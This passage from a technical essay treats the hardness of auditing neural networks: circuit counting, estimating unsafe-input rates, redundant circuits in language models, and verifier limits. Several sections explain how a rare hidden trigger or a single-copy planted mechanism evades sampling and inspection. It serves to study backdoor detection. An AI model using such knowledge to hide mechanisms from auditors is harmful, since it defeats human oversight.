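where $N$ is the true count. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that, for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, about $\log n$ calls to an NP oracle are necessary and sufficient, where $n$ is the number of yes-or-no variables. With 1,000 variables, the count can be as high as $2^{1000}$. An estimate within a factor of two only has to pick out the right power of two from about 1,000, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

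The method discards solutions at random until few enough remain to list. For the clique network, the auditor tosses a coin for each hidden neuron to choose a random group. Another toss determines whether to keep only the circuits that include an even number of neurons from that group or only those that include an odd number. On average, this condition excludes half the circuits. After four such conditions, about eight of the 126 sufficient circuits should remain. If a solver finds exactly eight, the estimate is $8\times 2^4 = 128$. Repeating the procedure and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

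The method works because random parity conditions seldom remove far more solutions than expected. A bound in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) implies that if there are at least $16\times 2^l$ solutions, at least one satisfies all $l$ conditions with probability of about 93% or more.

In practice, a SAT solver takes the place of the oracle. Chakraborty and colleagues report that ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, routinely handles problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. They also proved that the solver's ability to return a solution when one exists does not reduce the number of calls needed, apart from a possible factor of $\log\log n$.

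The translation into SAT must also produce a formula with exactly as many solutions as there are circuits. In the formula given earlier for the clique network, an edge variable can be true only if its neuron is active, but it can be false whether or not the neuron is active. This doesn't matter when the auditor wants one small circuit. Without the size limit, though, the formula has 42 solutions for the whole network, one for every choice of three or more of its six active edges. Requiring each edge variable to be true exactly when its neuron is active removes the duplicates.

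Estimating the number of global circuits requires a more powerful solver. At each step, the auditor asks whether some circuit satisfies the parity conditions and matches the network on every input, which is a Σ2 question. Estimation therefore stays within the polynomial hierarchy, while exact counting does not unless the hierarchy collapses. Estimation is still no easier than searching for a circuit, because an estimate with a guaranteed relative error can be zero only if the true count is zero.

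### When random sampling fails

An auditor can estimate the count without a solver by testing random circuits and multiplying the fraction that are sufficient by the total number of circuits. In the clique network, a thousand samples would include about 62 sufficient circuits, enough for a fair estimate.

Random sampling fails when sufficient circuits are rare, even if there are many of them. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has about $3\times 10^{41}$ sets of 20 neurons. If $10^{18}$ of these were sufficient circuits, a random guess would succeed about once in $3\times 10^{23}$ tries, and at a thousand tries a second the first success would take about ten trillion years. Parity conditions avoid this problem because a solver searches for the circuits that satisfy them, though that search can itself take exponential time.

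Sampling inputs has the same weakness. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use a result Wilks published in 1942 to calculate what a run of successful tests establishes. If

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}$$

random inputs all give the required output, then the auditor can have confidence $1-\delta$ that at least a fraction $R$ of all inputs do. For 99.9% confidence that the flaw appears on no more than 0.5% of requests, 1,379 clean samples are enough. Lowering the limit to one in a million raises the number to 6.9 million.

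For the toy network with 40 inputs, showing by sampling that the rate is below one in 1.1 trillion would take 7.6 trillion clean samples. That is about seven times the number of possible input combinations, so testing each combination once would be quicker.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Researchers have done more practical work on counting unsafe inputs than on counting circuits. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of allowed inputs that give an unsafe output. It states that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, because Katz and colleagues' 2017 reduction from satisfiability gives one unsafe input for each solution of the formula.

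That reduction contains the error Sälzer and Lange found: it allows fractional values, so the network could have unsafe inputs that match no solution of the formula. Their corrected network preserves the count because its unsafe inputs are exactly the formula's solutions.

The exact counter in the 2023 paper calls a verifier twice on each region, once to look for an unsafe input and once to look for a safe one. If the region contains both, the counter cuts it in half and repeats this on each half. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs and the same hidden layers, it had not finished after 24 hours.

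The same paper's approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly samples unsafe inputs, splits the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After $s$ splits, it counts the unsafe inputs in the remaining region, multiplies by $2^s$, and divides by a safety factor of $2^\beta$. The average result is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true count, so by Markov's inequality a single run overestimates the count with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method takes the smallest result from $t$ runs, which is too high only if every run overestimates. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the probability of this is below 1%. Applying the method to safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

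Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Computing each interval for the violation rate took about four hours. The interval was 2.35% to 5.22% for one network and 0.45% to 5.01% for another, where the upper limit was about eleven times the lower. The lower limit is of little use for rare flaws. If only one input is unsafe, each cut has an even chance of discarding it, and a single run that discards it reduces the lower limit to zero.

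Later methods map the region of inputs that give a chosen output. RF-ProVe (Marzari and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to propose boxes of inputs, draws enough random samples from each box, and keeps the box only if all of them give that output. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced PREMAP2, which proves that every input in its region gives the chosen output but estimates the region's size by sampling.

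| Method | What it provides | Test case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | The exact violation rate | 2 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons | 3 to 4 hours |
| CountingProVe | An interval with 99% confidence | 5 inputs, six layers of 50 neurons | About 4 hours |
| RF-ProVe | A region covering 90% of the target, with 0.3% error | A controller for an aerospace task | 66 seconds |
| PREMAP2 | A proved region covering 90% of the target | Traffic signs, three layers of 300 neurons | Under 10 minutes in 85% of cases |
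| PREMAP2 | A proved region covering 90% of the target | Traffic signs, small convolutional network | Under 10 minutes in 70% of cases |

In the traffic-sign tests, only a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could vary. PREMAP2 measured how many patch patterns leave the classification unchanged, which is close to testing whether a trigger exists. But it stopped once it had covered about 90% of the harmless patterns, and a single uncovered pattern could be a trigger. RF-ProVe can also miss a rare trigger, because it uses 20,000 random inputs to decide where to search, and these would probably include no example of a flaw that occurs once in a million inputs.

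*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weights inputs by how likely they are to occur. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to prove some entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The method keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. It was up to ten times faster than basic methods that split the space without such guidance, but a sufficiently rare trigger can remain in an undecided box.

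## Whether many circuits help the search or hide the mechanism

Adolfi and colleagues remark that redundancy, the presence of many circuits for the same behaviour, makes a heuristic search more likely to find a circuit, but also that each circuit is a competing explanation of the behaviour. The first claim holds mainly for large circuits that explain little. The second has considerable experimental support, although it is often unclear whether the competing circuits are different mechanisms or the same mechanism with different unnecessary components included.

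### Twenty copies of one mechanism

Suppose the security flaw depends on any one of $m$ separate chains, each made of four hidden neurons that pass their value from one to the next. Every weight is 1, every bias is 0 and the request is $x = 1$. The output neuron gives 1, which represents the flaw, if at least one chain delivers a signal. A circuit is sufficient exactly when it contains a whole chain.

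An auditor tosses a coin for each hidden neuron and keeps those that come up heads. A given chain survives with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, so the chance that the circuit contains at least one whole chain is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^m.$$

To stop the flaw, the auditor has to break every chain. That takes at least $m$ removals, one from each chain, and there are $4^m$ ways to choose them. The last column of the table assumes that the network has no other hidden neurons.

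| Copies | Chance that a random half contains a whole chain | Removals needed to stop the flaw | Sets of that size that stop it | Chance that a random set of that size stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 4 | Certain |
| 5 | 28% | 5 | 1,024 | 7% |
| 20 | 72% | 20 | About 1.1 trillion | One in 3.2 million |

The 72% overstates how much redundancy helps, because the auditor has found only that half the network is enough, which is about 500 neurons in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. A random set of four neurons is a complete chain about once in 41 billion tries if there is one copy, and once in 2.1 billion if there are 20, so random guessing is impractical even with 20 copies.

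The copies don't help a search that deletes neurons one at a time. Because this network has no negative weights, the search ends with a single complete chain after at most 1,000 tests, whether the network starts with one chain or 20. The copies affect only which chain the search returns, which depends on the order of deletion.

A large number of circuits also doesn't remove the worst-case hardness. Suppose every vertex in the graph behind the clique network gets a twin with the same neighbours, with no edge between the twins. Each clique of size $k$ becomes $2^k$ cliques, because either twin can stand in for each vertex. For $k = 20$, the new network has more than a million suitable circuits for every one in the old network. The search is still NP-hard, because a fast method for finding any of these circuits would also find a clique in the original graph.

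### What redundancy changes for each audit task

Having many circuits makes it harder to interpret tests that try to confirm one. Each of the 20 chains is sufficient to produce the flaw, and one run shows this for any given chain. But if the auditor deletes any one chain from the full network, the flaw remains because the other 19 still produce it. An auditor who relied on this deletion test would wrongly reject all 20 chains.

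Disabling the flaw takes more work but is feasible in this network. The auditor finds a chain by deleting neurons one at a time from a copy of the network, removes one of that chain's neurons from the original, and repeats until the flaw stops. This takes 20 rounds of at most 80 tests each. If the circuits overlapped, the procedure would still end, but it might remove more neurons than necessary. Finding the smallest set of neurons to remove is the necessary circuit problem, which is NP-hard.

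How hard a behaviour is to disable depends less on how many circuits produce it than on what those circuits share. Three ways of wiring 80 hidden neurons, arranged in four layers of 20, show this.

| Wiring | Minimal circuits | Removals needed | Sets of that size that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate chains | 20 | 20 | About 1.1 trillion |
| Every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer | 160,000 | 20 | 4 |
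| 20 chains that all pass through one extra neuron | 20 | 1 | 1 |

With full wiring, almost any random half of the network is sufficient, but the only way to stop the flaw with 20 removals is to delete an entire layer. With the extra neuron, the auditor has 20 competing explanations of the flaw but can disable all the circuits at once. An auditor who plans to intervene therefore needs to know which neurons the circuits share.

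Redundancy would help an auditor show that a network contains no hazardous mechanism if the auditor could count on any such mechanism having many copies. Suppose an auditor inspects a random 5% of the neurons and would recognise any neuron that belonged to the mechanism. The chance of finding at least one such neuron is 19% if the mechanism is a single four-neuron chain and 98% if there are 20 such chains. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against a mechanism with many copies but poor evidence against one with a single copy, which is what an attacker who wanted to hide a flaw would plant. Redundancy does not help behavioural testing, because all 20 chains respond to the same request and the extra copies do not make that request easier to find.

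### Enumerating every explanation of a small network

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Méloux and colleagues as the most systematic demonstration that explanations of a network need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

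Researchers tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. One is to find a circuit and then work out what algorithm it runs. The other is to start with an algorithm and then look for a part of the network that carries it out. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several different algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations increased greatly with the size of the network.

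One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron might output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 means "true", the neuron computes "and". If 0 means "true" for both the inputs and the output, it computes "or", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. Both descriptions predict the output perfectly, so no experiment on that neuron alone can distinguish them. To choose between them, a researcher has to know how the rest of the network uses the values.

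This ambiguity need not matter to an auditor who only wants to delete the neuron, since both interpretations identify the same neuron. The existence of multiple circuits matters more, but toy networks don't show whether it occurs in models that people use.

### Twelve neurons in three language models

Yavuz tested this with two-step questions in language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching the 12 selected neurons usually changed the model's answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar", while patching 12 random neurons never did. Testing every subset of each group also shows whether two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

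| Model | Questions where the full group changes the answer | Of these, questions with two disjoint subsets that each change it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These subsets are enough to change an answer within the full model, but they would not produce the answer if run alone. The result is therefore more relevant to disabling and steering than to explanation.

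The model's confidence seems to explain much of the variation. Yavuz measured it as the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to the right answer and to the intermediate one. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the difference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new questions.

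This is to be expected because the neurons' effects were nearly additive. The rescaled sum of their separate effects explained between 84% and 90% of the variation across subsets. Suppose 12 neurons each move the model one unit toward the other answer. If the model's lead for the right answer is just under four units, any four neurons are enough to change the answer. There are 495 such sets, and the 12 neurons can be split into three of them with no overlap. If the lead is just under seven units, seven neurons are needed. There are 792 sets of seven, but any two share at least two neurons because two separate sets would require 14. A larger lead can therefore increase the number of alternatives while leaving no two that are disjoint.

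In this picture, all 12 neurons push in the same direction, so it makes little sense to ask which four are the mechanism. The size of a "sufficient" subset reflects how hard the answer is to change. It would be better to report how much each neuron contributes and how large the lead is.

Some of the disjoint subsets may also do less than they appear to. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the right answer's lead still fell by roughly half as much as it did with the intended values. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which many sets of neurons could do. The evidence for the disjoint subsets also comes only from logits. Yavuz checked four small subsets for the *Lion King* question by letting Qwen write its answer, but these were not disjoint, since all four contained the same two neurons.

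### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Finding one circuit doesn't show whether others exist. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for alternatives. Its main task is indirect object identification, in which the model is given a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to" and is correct if it prefers "Alice" to "Bob". Each circuit is a subset of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. An optimizer adjusts a score for each connection until it has a small set that does the task with every other connection set to zero. On later runs, the optimizer is also penalized for each connection it reuses from an earlier circuit.

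Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, answered every test sentence correctly. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit. They distinguish the circuits they found from the backup mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2. A backup head does little in normal use and takes over when researchers ablate the main one. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are already active when the model runs normally.

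Unlike the 20 chains, these circuits do not behave like independent copies, because deleting the first does not leave the second working. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit's 1,158 connections from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the second circuit needs the 96 shared connections, or some of the connections left in the model interfere with it, as a neuron with a negative weight can. Deleting so many connections may also do general damage.

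Repeated searches suggest that the shared connections matter. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty and found circuits that averaged 929 connections. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues treat the overlap as negligible. When they intersected the circuits until only 11 connections remained, those 11 alone still did the task with over 90% accuracy. The other 900 or so connections in each circuit, which account for nearly all the differences between circuits, add less than ten percentage points of accuracy.

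They then searched within the 11 and found three that reach 86.7% on their own. The three form a path from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head near the end of the model, and from that head to the output. They also deleted these three from the otherwise intact model.

| Number of the three connections deleted from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
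| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the second row, since no single connection is indispensable. The third row matters more to an auditor who wants to disable the behaviour. Deleting just two of the 32,500 connections makes the model choose the wrong name more often than not, even though the search can find many different circuits. An auditor who tested connections one at a time would have missed this, and testing every pair would take about 530 million runs. The many circuits helped here, because intersecting them led almost directly to the three connections.

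The three connections are not a complete answer. The task mixes sentences with two orders of names, and when Chen and colleagues searched on each order separately, they found working circuits that used none of the three. Connections that every circuit for the mixed task seems to need can therefore be unnecessary for each half of it. The two halves may use partly different routes, in which case asking for "the circuit for indirect object identification" would be a badly specified query.

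### Why rival circuits should be expected

Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits must exist under certain assumptions. The main one is that, near a given input, each connection adds a fixed amount to the quantity that decides the answer. A circuit's output is then the sum of the amounts added by the connections it keeps. There are far more circuits than distinguishable sums, so some different circuits must have outputs that can't be told apart.

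A set of forty connections has about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each connection contributes between 0 and 1 and we can tell sums apart to the nearest thousandth, there are only about 40,000 distinguishable sums, so on average 27 million subsets share each one. When the right answer leads by some margin, small differences in the sum don't change the model's answer, so all the subsets near a given sum produce the same answer, even though some of them have few connections in common.

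The theorem explains why a search can find different circuits, but we learn little from it about the model's own computation. Sums can match by accident, and one that matches on the chosen test sentences may not match on others, so not every match is a second mechanism that the model has learned.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues then asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the model reads a list of words in which a run of five words occurs twice, and it must follow the second run with the word that followed the first. They made four versions of the task, each using words from a different frequency band, from rarer to very common, and a control version with a natural mixture. For each version, they ran ACDC, the greedy search that deletes connections, on three separate sets of examples in five Pythia models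 with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits, each of which did the task better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 38%, so repeating the search with new words of the same frequency changed the circuit almost as much as changing the frequency did.

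To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found only in one frequency band's circuits and added them to the core that all five versions shared. Specialized connections should have helped mainly with words from their own band, but these helped with the other versions 81% to 97% as much as with their own. Without the core, they could not do the task. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that most versions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

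A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected a real one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given the other. Direct ablation showed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the same tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

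They conclude that the search picks one circuit from many interchangeable ones. The result covers only narrow tasks (copying and, in a smaller replication, subject–verb agreement), and it does not rule out specialization within a component or at particular positions in the text. It also does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues, whose optimizer pushed each circuit to differ from the others.

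Deleting any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to zero or nearly zero, even though the search could find many others. As in the GPT-2 study, the circuits look more like chains that pass through a common bottleneck than like separate chains, which matters for disabling the mechanism.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This could mislead an auditor, because circuits tested this way can all seem to work equally well even when some would fail with only the connections the search kept.

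### How the choice of unit affects the answer

Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many also depends on what the auditor counts as a part. Li and Subramani ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models. They also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the tenth of the model's units with the highest estimated importance. They then asked what share of a typical example's circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

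The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. So the same models, on the same tasks, seem to have one stable circuit at the coarse level and an almost entirely different circuit for every example at the fine level.

The coarse circuits are stable partly because they contain much the same components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A circuit that also appears for addition and multiple-choice science questions does not identify the mechanism of a security flaw. Few neurons recurred within a task, but zeroing them reduced accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did. Those few neurons are the better target for disabling one behaviour without harming others, even though they are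 only a small fraction of what the model uses on any one example.

Splitting the model's activity into learned features, which many researchers hope will match human concepts better than neurons do, did not solve the problem in a preliminary test on one model. Li and Subramani found that circuits built from features were about as specific to a task as circuits built from neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

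### Whether an auditor needs a unique explanation

One response is that a circuit does not need to be unique. Adolfi and colleagues take a pragmatic view of explanation, in which a good circuit is a short description that helps someone predict or control the model. For example, an auditor who wants to change the model's answer to one of Yavuz's questions can use either of two disjoint subsets.

This works only if the circuit supports the prediction that the auditor needs. Each of the 20 chains correctly predicts the network's output on $x$, but deleting that chain will not stop the flaw. A circuit can therefore predict what the network does without predicting what it will do after an intervention. An auditor who expects the deletion to stop the flaw can discover the mistake on a known request with one deletion and one run.

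A circuit's errors are harder to discover on unknown requests, but rival circuits can help. If several circuits match the model on the test requests but two of them disagree on a new one, at least one is wrong, and running the full model on that request shows which. Choosing tests where the circuits disagree is therefore more useful than sampling more requests of the same kind. Agreement among the circuits proves less, since they may all omit the same rare trigger.

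Another response is to add requirements until only one circuit meets them. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that this can work. They ran Edge Pruning, another method that optimizes a set of connections, with two objectives. One required the circuit only to choose the right answer, and the other required it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

| Task | Lowest overlap between two circuits, right answer only | Lowest overlap, all probabilities |
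|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6% | 34% |
| Completing program documentation | 11% | 34% |

The stricter requirement made the circuits more alike, but they were still far from identical. Chen and colleagues suspect that the added similarity comes from connections each circuit had to keep to maintain the model's general output, which have little to do with the task.

Li and Subramani's results give another reason for caution about agreement. They found circuits with two attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components in slightly different ways. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. When a method keeps returning similar circuits, the similarity may therefore reflect the method's biases, so an auditor checking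 whether a circuit is stable should repeat the search with a different method as well as with different data.

In some networks, no requirement on outputs can single out one circuit. The 20 chains have the same size, give the same output on every input and respond identically to every intervention, so if one chain passes a test, the others do too. An auditor could define the mechanism as all 20 chains together, which is unique by construction, but would then have to find every chain and show that there are no others.

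## Whether worst-case hardness describes trained networks

The networks in the hardness proofs were not trained. Adolfi and colleagues built the clique network from a graph, and it only copies its input. Other proofs turn a logical formula into a network whose unsafe inputs are the formula's solutions. A critic can reasonably object that these networks are encoded puzzles that an auditor will never encounter.

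Another reason for the objection is that training adjusts weights gradually to fit data, so it reaches only a tiny fraction of the networks that someone could write down. The networks it reaches may share regularities, such as redundant circuits, that a search could exploit. Engineers also routinely solve large practical instances of NP-hard problems. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification, for example, is NP-hard in general, but that verifiers have rapidly become more scalable and effective in practice.

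A reduction proves that every fast method fails on some networks, but training may never produce those networks. Even so, proving that trained networks are easy to audit would require identifying a property they share and showing that a fast algorithm can use it. No such theorem is known for complete verification or for finding small circuits, so the case for optimism rests on the record of existing tools and on a few candidate properties.

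### What verifiers can do

An annual competition gives the best public measure of complete verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. In each task, the tool must prove within a time limit that a network has a stated property on every input in a given set, or find an input that violates it. The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. About a third of the tasks it solved came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters (weights and biases).

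| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Tasks the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for controllers, over all states in a bounded range | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
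| Classifiers of small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, but the winner solved every VGG16 task and only 61.5% of the transformer tasks. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and Ferlez and Shoukry's theorem already implied that lattice networks are tractable when the number of inputs is fixed. The tasks that cover a network's whole operating range all involve few inputs, and each image task covers only changes to the pixels of one known picture.

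The networks in the 3-SAT row follow the same pattern as those in the hardness proofs, yet four tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for a SAT solver. Hardness describes how the work grows with size, so even networks from a hardness proof can be easy to check when they are small.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks in the competition, apparently a better result than the winner's. However, the benchmark's designers had removed tasks with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a verifier that gives false proofs. The organizers also penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs confirmation.

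Some networks remain hard to certify even though their developers trained them to make this easy. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, and 5% timed out. Widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3% for one pair of classifiers but made no difference for another. The competition used 60 of these tasks, chosen to include many difficult ones, and the winner solved 38.

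The same function can also be easier or harder to verify depending on how the network computes it. A program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are unstable, while its outputs stay the same. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network that computes a simple function will be easy to verify.

These tools are improving quickly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. But the tools are still far from handling language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG16 and over 100,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers, and the leading models are even larger. An audit for the security flaw would also have to cover every permitted request, rather than just small variations on one request. Even a verifier that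 could do this would not determine whether a hidden trigger exists, which is a harder question.

### Adding noise to the weights

The networks in the proofs may be hard to audit only because their weights line up exactly. Trained networks have no such coincidences, and a little random noise in the weights might make a hard network easy to audit.

Smoothed analysis can test this idea. An adversary chooses the worst possible problem, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the analyst measures the average running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this approach in 2004 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice despite its slow worst-case running time.

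Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that verification has no comparable guarantee. The noise changes each weight and bias $q$ to

$$\tilde q = \text{the value of } q+\sigma Z, \text{ rounded to a fine grid and clipped to } [-2,2],$$

where $Z$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. Suppose some complete verifier had an average running time that was polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and $1/\sigma$, whatever network the adversary chose. Then NP would be contained in BPP, the class for randomized algorithms, which most theorists doubt. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed noise level of $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, when the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

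The proof needs the highest output of an unsafe network to exceed that of a safe one by an amount that grows as fast as the combined effect of small errors in the weights. In many hardness proofs this gap is fixed, for example at 1, and errors in thousands of weights can add up to more than that and change the right answer.

Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT supplies one. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, even with the promise that one of the two holds. Soltanalian represents each clause by four ReLU neurons, which together contribute

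$$\frac23\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{relu}\!\left(\ell_j-\frac12\right)-\mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\frac13\right)$$

to the output. Here $\ell_j$ is 1 if the clause's $j$th condition is true and 0 if it is false. The contribution is 0 if all three conditions are false. If one is true, it is $\frac13 - 0$. If two are true, it is $\frac23-\frac13$, and if all three are true, it is $1-\frac23$, so every true clause contributes exactly $\frac13$. Fractional inputs gain nothing, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the total.

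For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the highest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 in the other case. An output above 1,900 counts as unsafe, leaving a margin of 100 on each side. The noise affects up to about 84,000 weights and biases. Even if every error pushed the output in the same direction, the shift would average at most about 54. The chance that noise changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$ for $m$ clauses, which is negligible here. Someone could therefore determine which kind of formula they had by adding noise to its network and running the supposed verifier, stopping it if it took far longer than average.

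Soltanalian's numerical checks illustrate why the growing gap matters. Soltanalian combined blocks of eight clauses and measured the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time. As the number of blocks rose from one to 128, this level stayed near 0.0011 when the gap grew with the network, but fell from 0.0012 to less than 0.00001 when the gap was fixed.

The noise model leaves out most of what distinguishes trained networks from adversarial ones. It starts with a network that an adversary designed to encode a formula and adds too little noise to destroy the encoding, whereas training might never produce anything like a formula. Soltanalian explicitly leaves open the possibility that training creates margins a fast verifier could use. The noise also doesn't change the set of inputs or the threshold for an unsafe output. So the theorem rules out one explanation for why verification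 might be easy in practice, namely that hard cases depend on exact weights.

The theorem concerns verification, not circuit discovery, but the clique network also does not depend on exact weights. If the output bias in the 13-neuron example is −2.5 instead of −2, the triangle's circuit has a sum of 0.5, and every other eight-neuron circuit has a sum of −0.5 or less. The triangle's circuit then remains the only sufficient circuit of that size even if every bias and connection weight changes by up to 0.01. Larger cliques tolerate less noise because the errors of more neurons add up while the gap between the sums stays fixed.

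### Considering only realistic inputs

Verification covers many inputs that nobody would send, such as images of pure static. Restricting it to realistic inputs might make the problem easier.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study this restriction for explanations based on input features. They add a second model $\pi$, a detector that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. A set of features $S$ then explains a decision $f(x)$ if

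$$\pi(x_S;z)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_S;z)=f(x)\qquad\text{for every } z,$$

where $(x_S; z)$ keeps the features in $S$ as they are in $x$ and takes the others from $z$. If the detector accepts everything, this is the ordinary definition.

They prove that the restricted question is at least as hard as the same kind of question about the detector. Their running example is a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Without the restriction, a fast algorithm can find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's decision and has no superfluous pixels. But detecting whether an image looks like a 0 or a 1 at all may require a neural network, and with such a detector the task becomes NP-hard.

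A simpler case shows how the difficulty can come from the detector. Suppose a classifier outputs its first feature, which is 0 on the input $x$, and someone asks whether any realistic input would get the other answer. Suppose also that the detector accepts an input whose first feature is 1 exactly when the remaining features satisfy some logical formula. The answer is then yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the question is NP-hard even though the classifier is trivial.

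This detector is as artificial as the clique network, so a critic can raise the same objection to it. But the auditor now needs a precise definition of "realistic", and any definition accurate enough to be useful is likely to be a complicated learned model. Amir and colleagues point out that modelling which inputs occur is often harder than the original prediction task.

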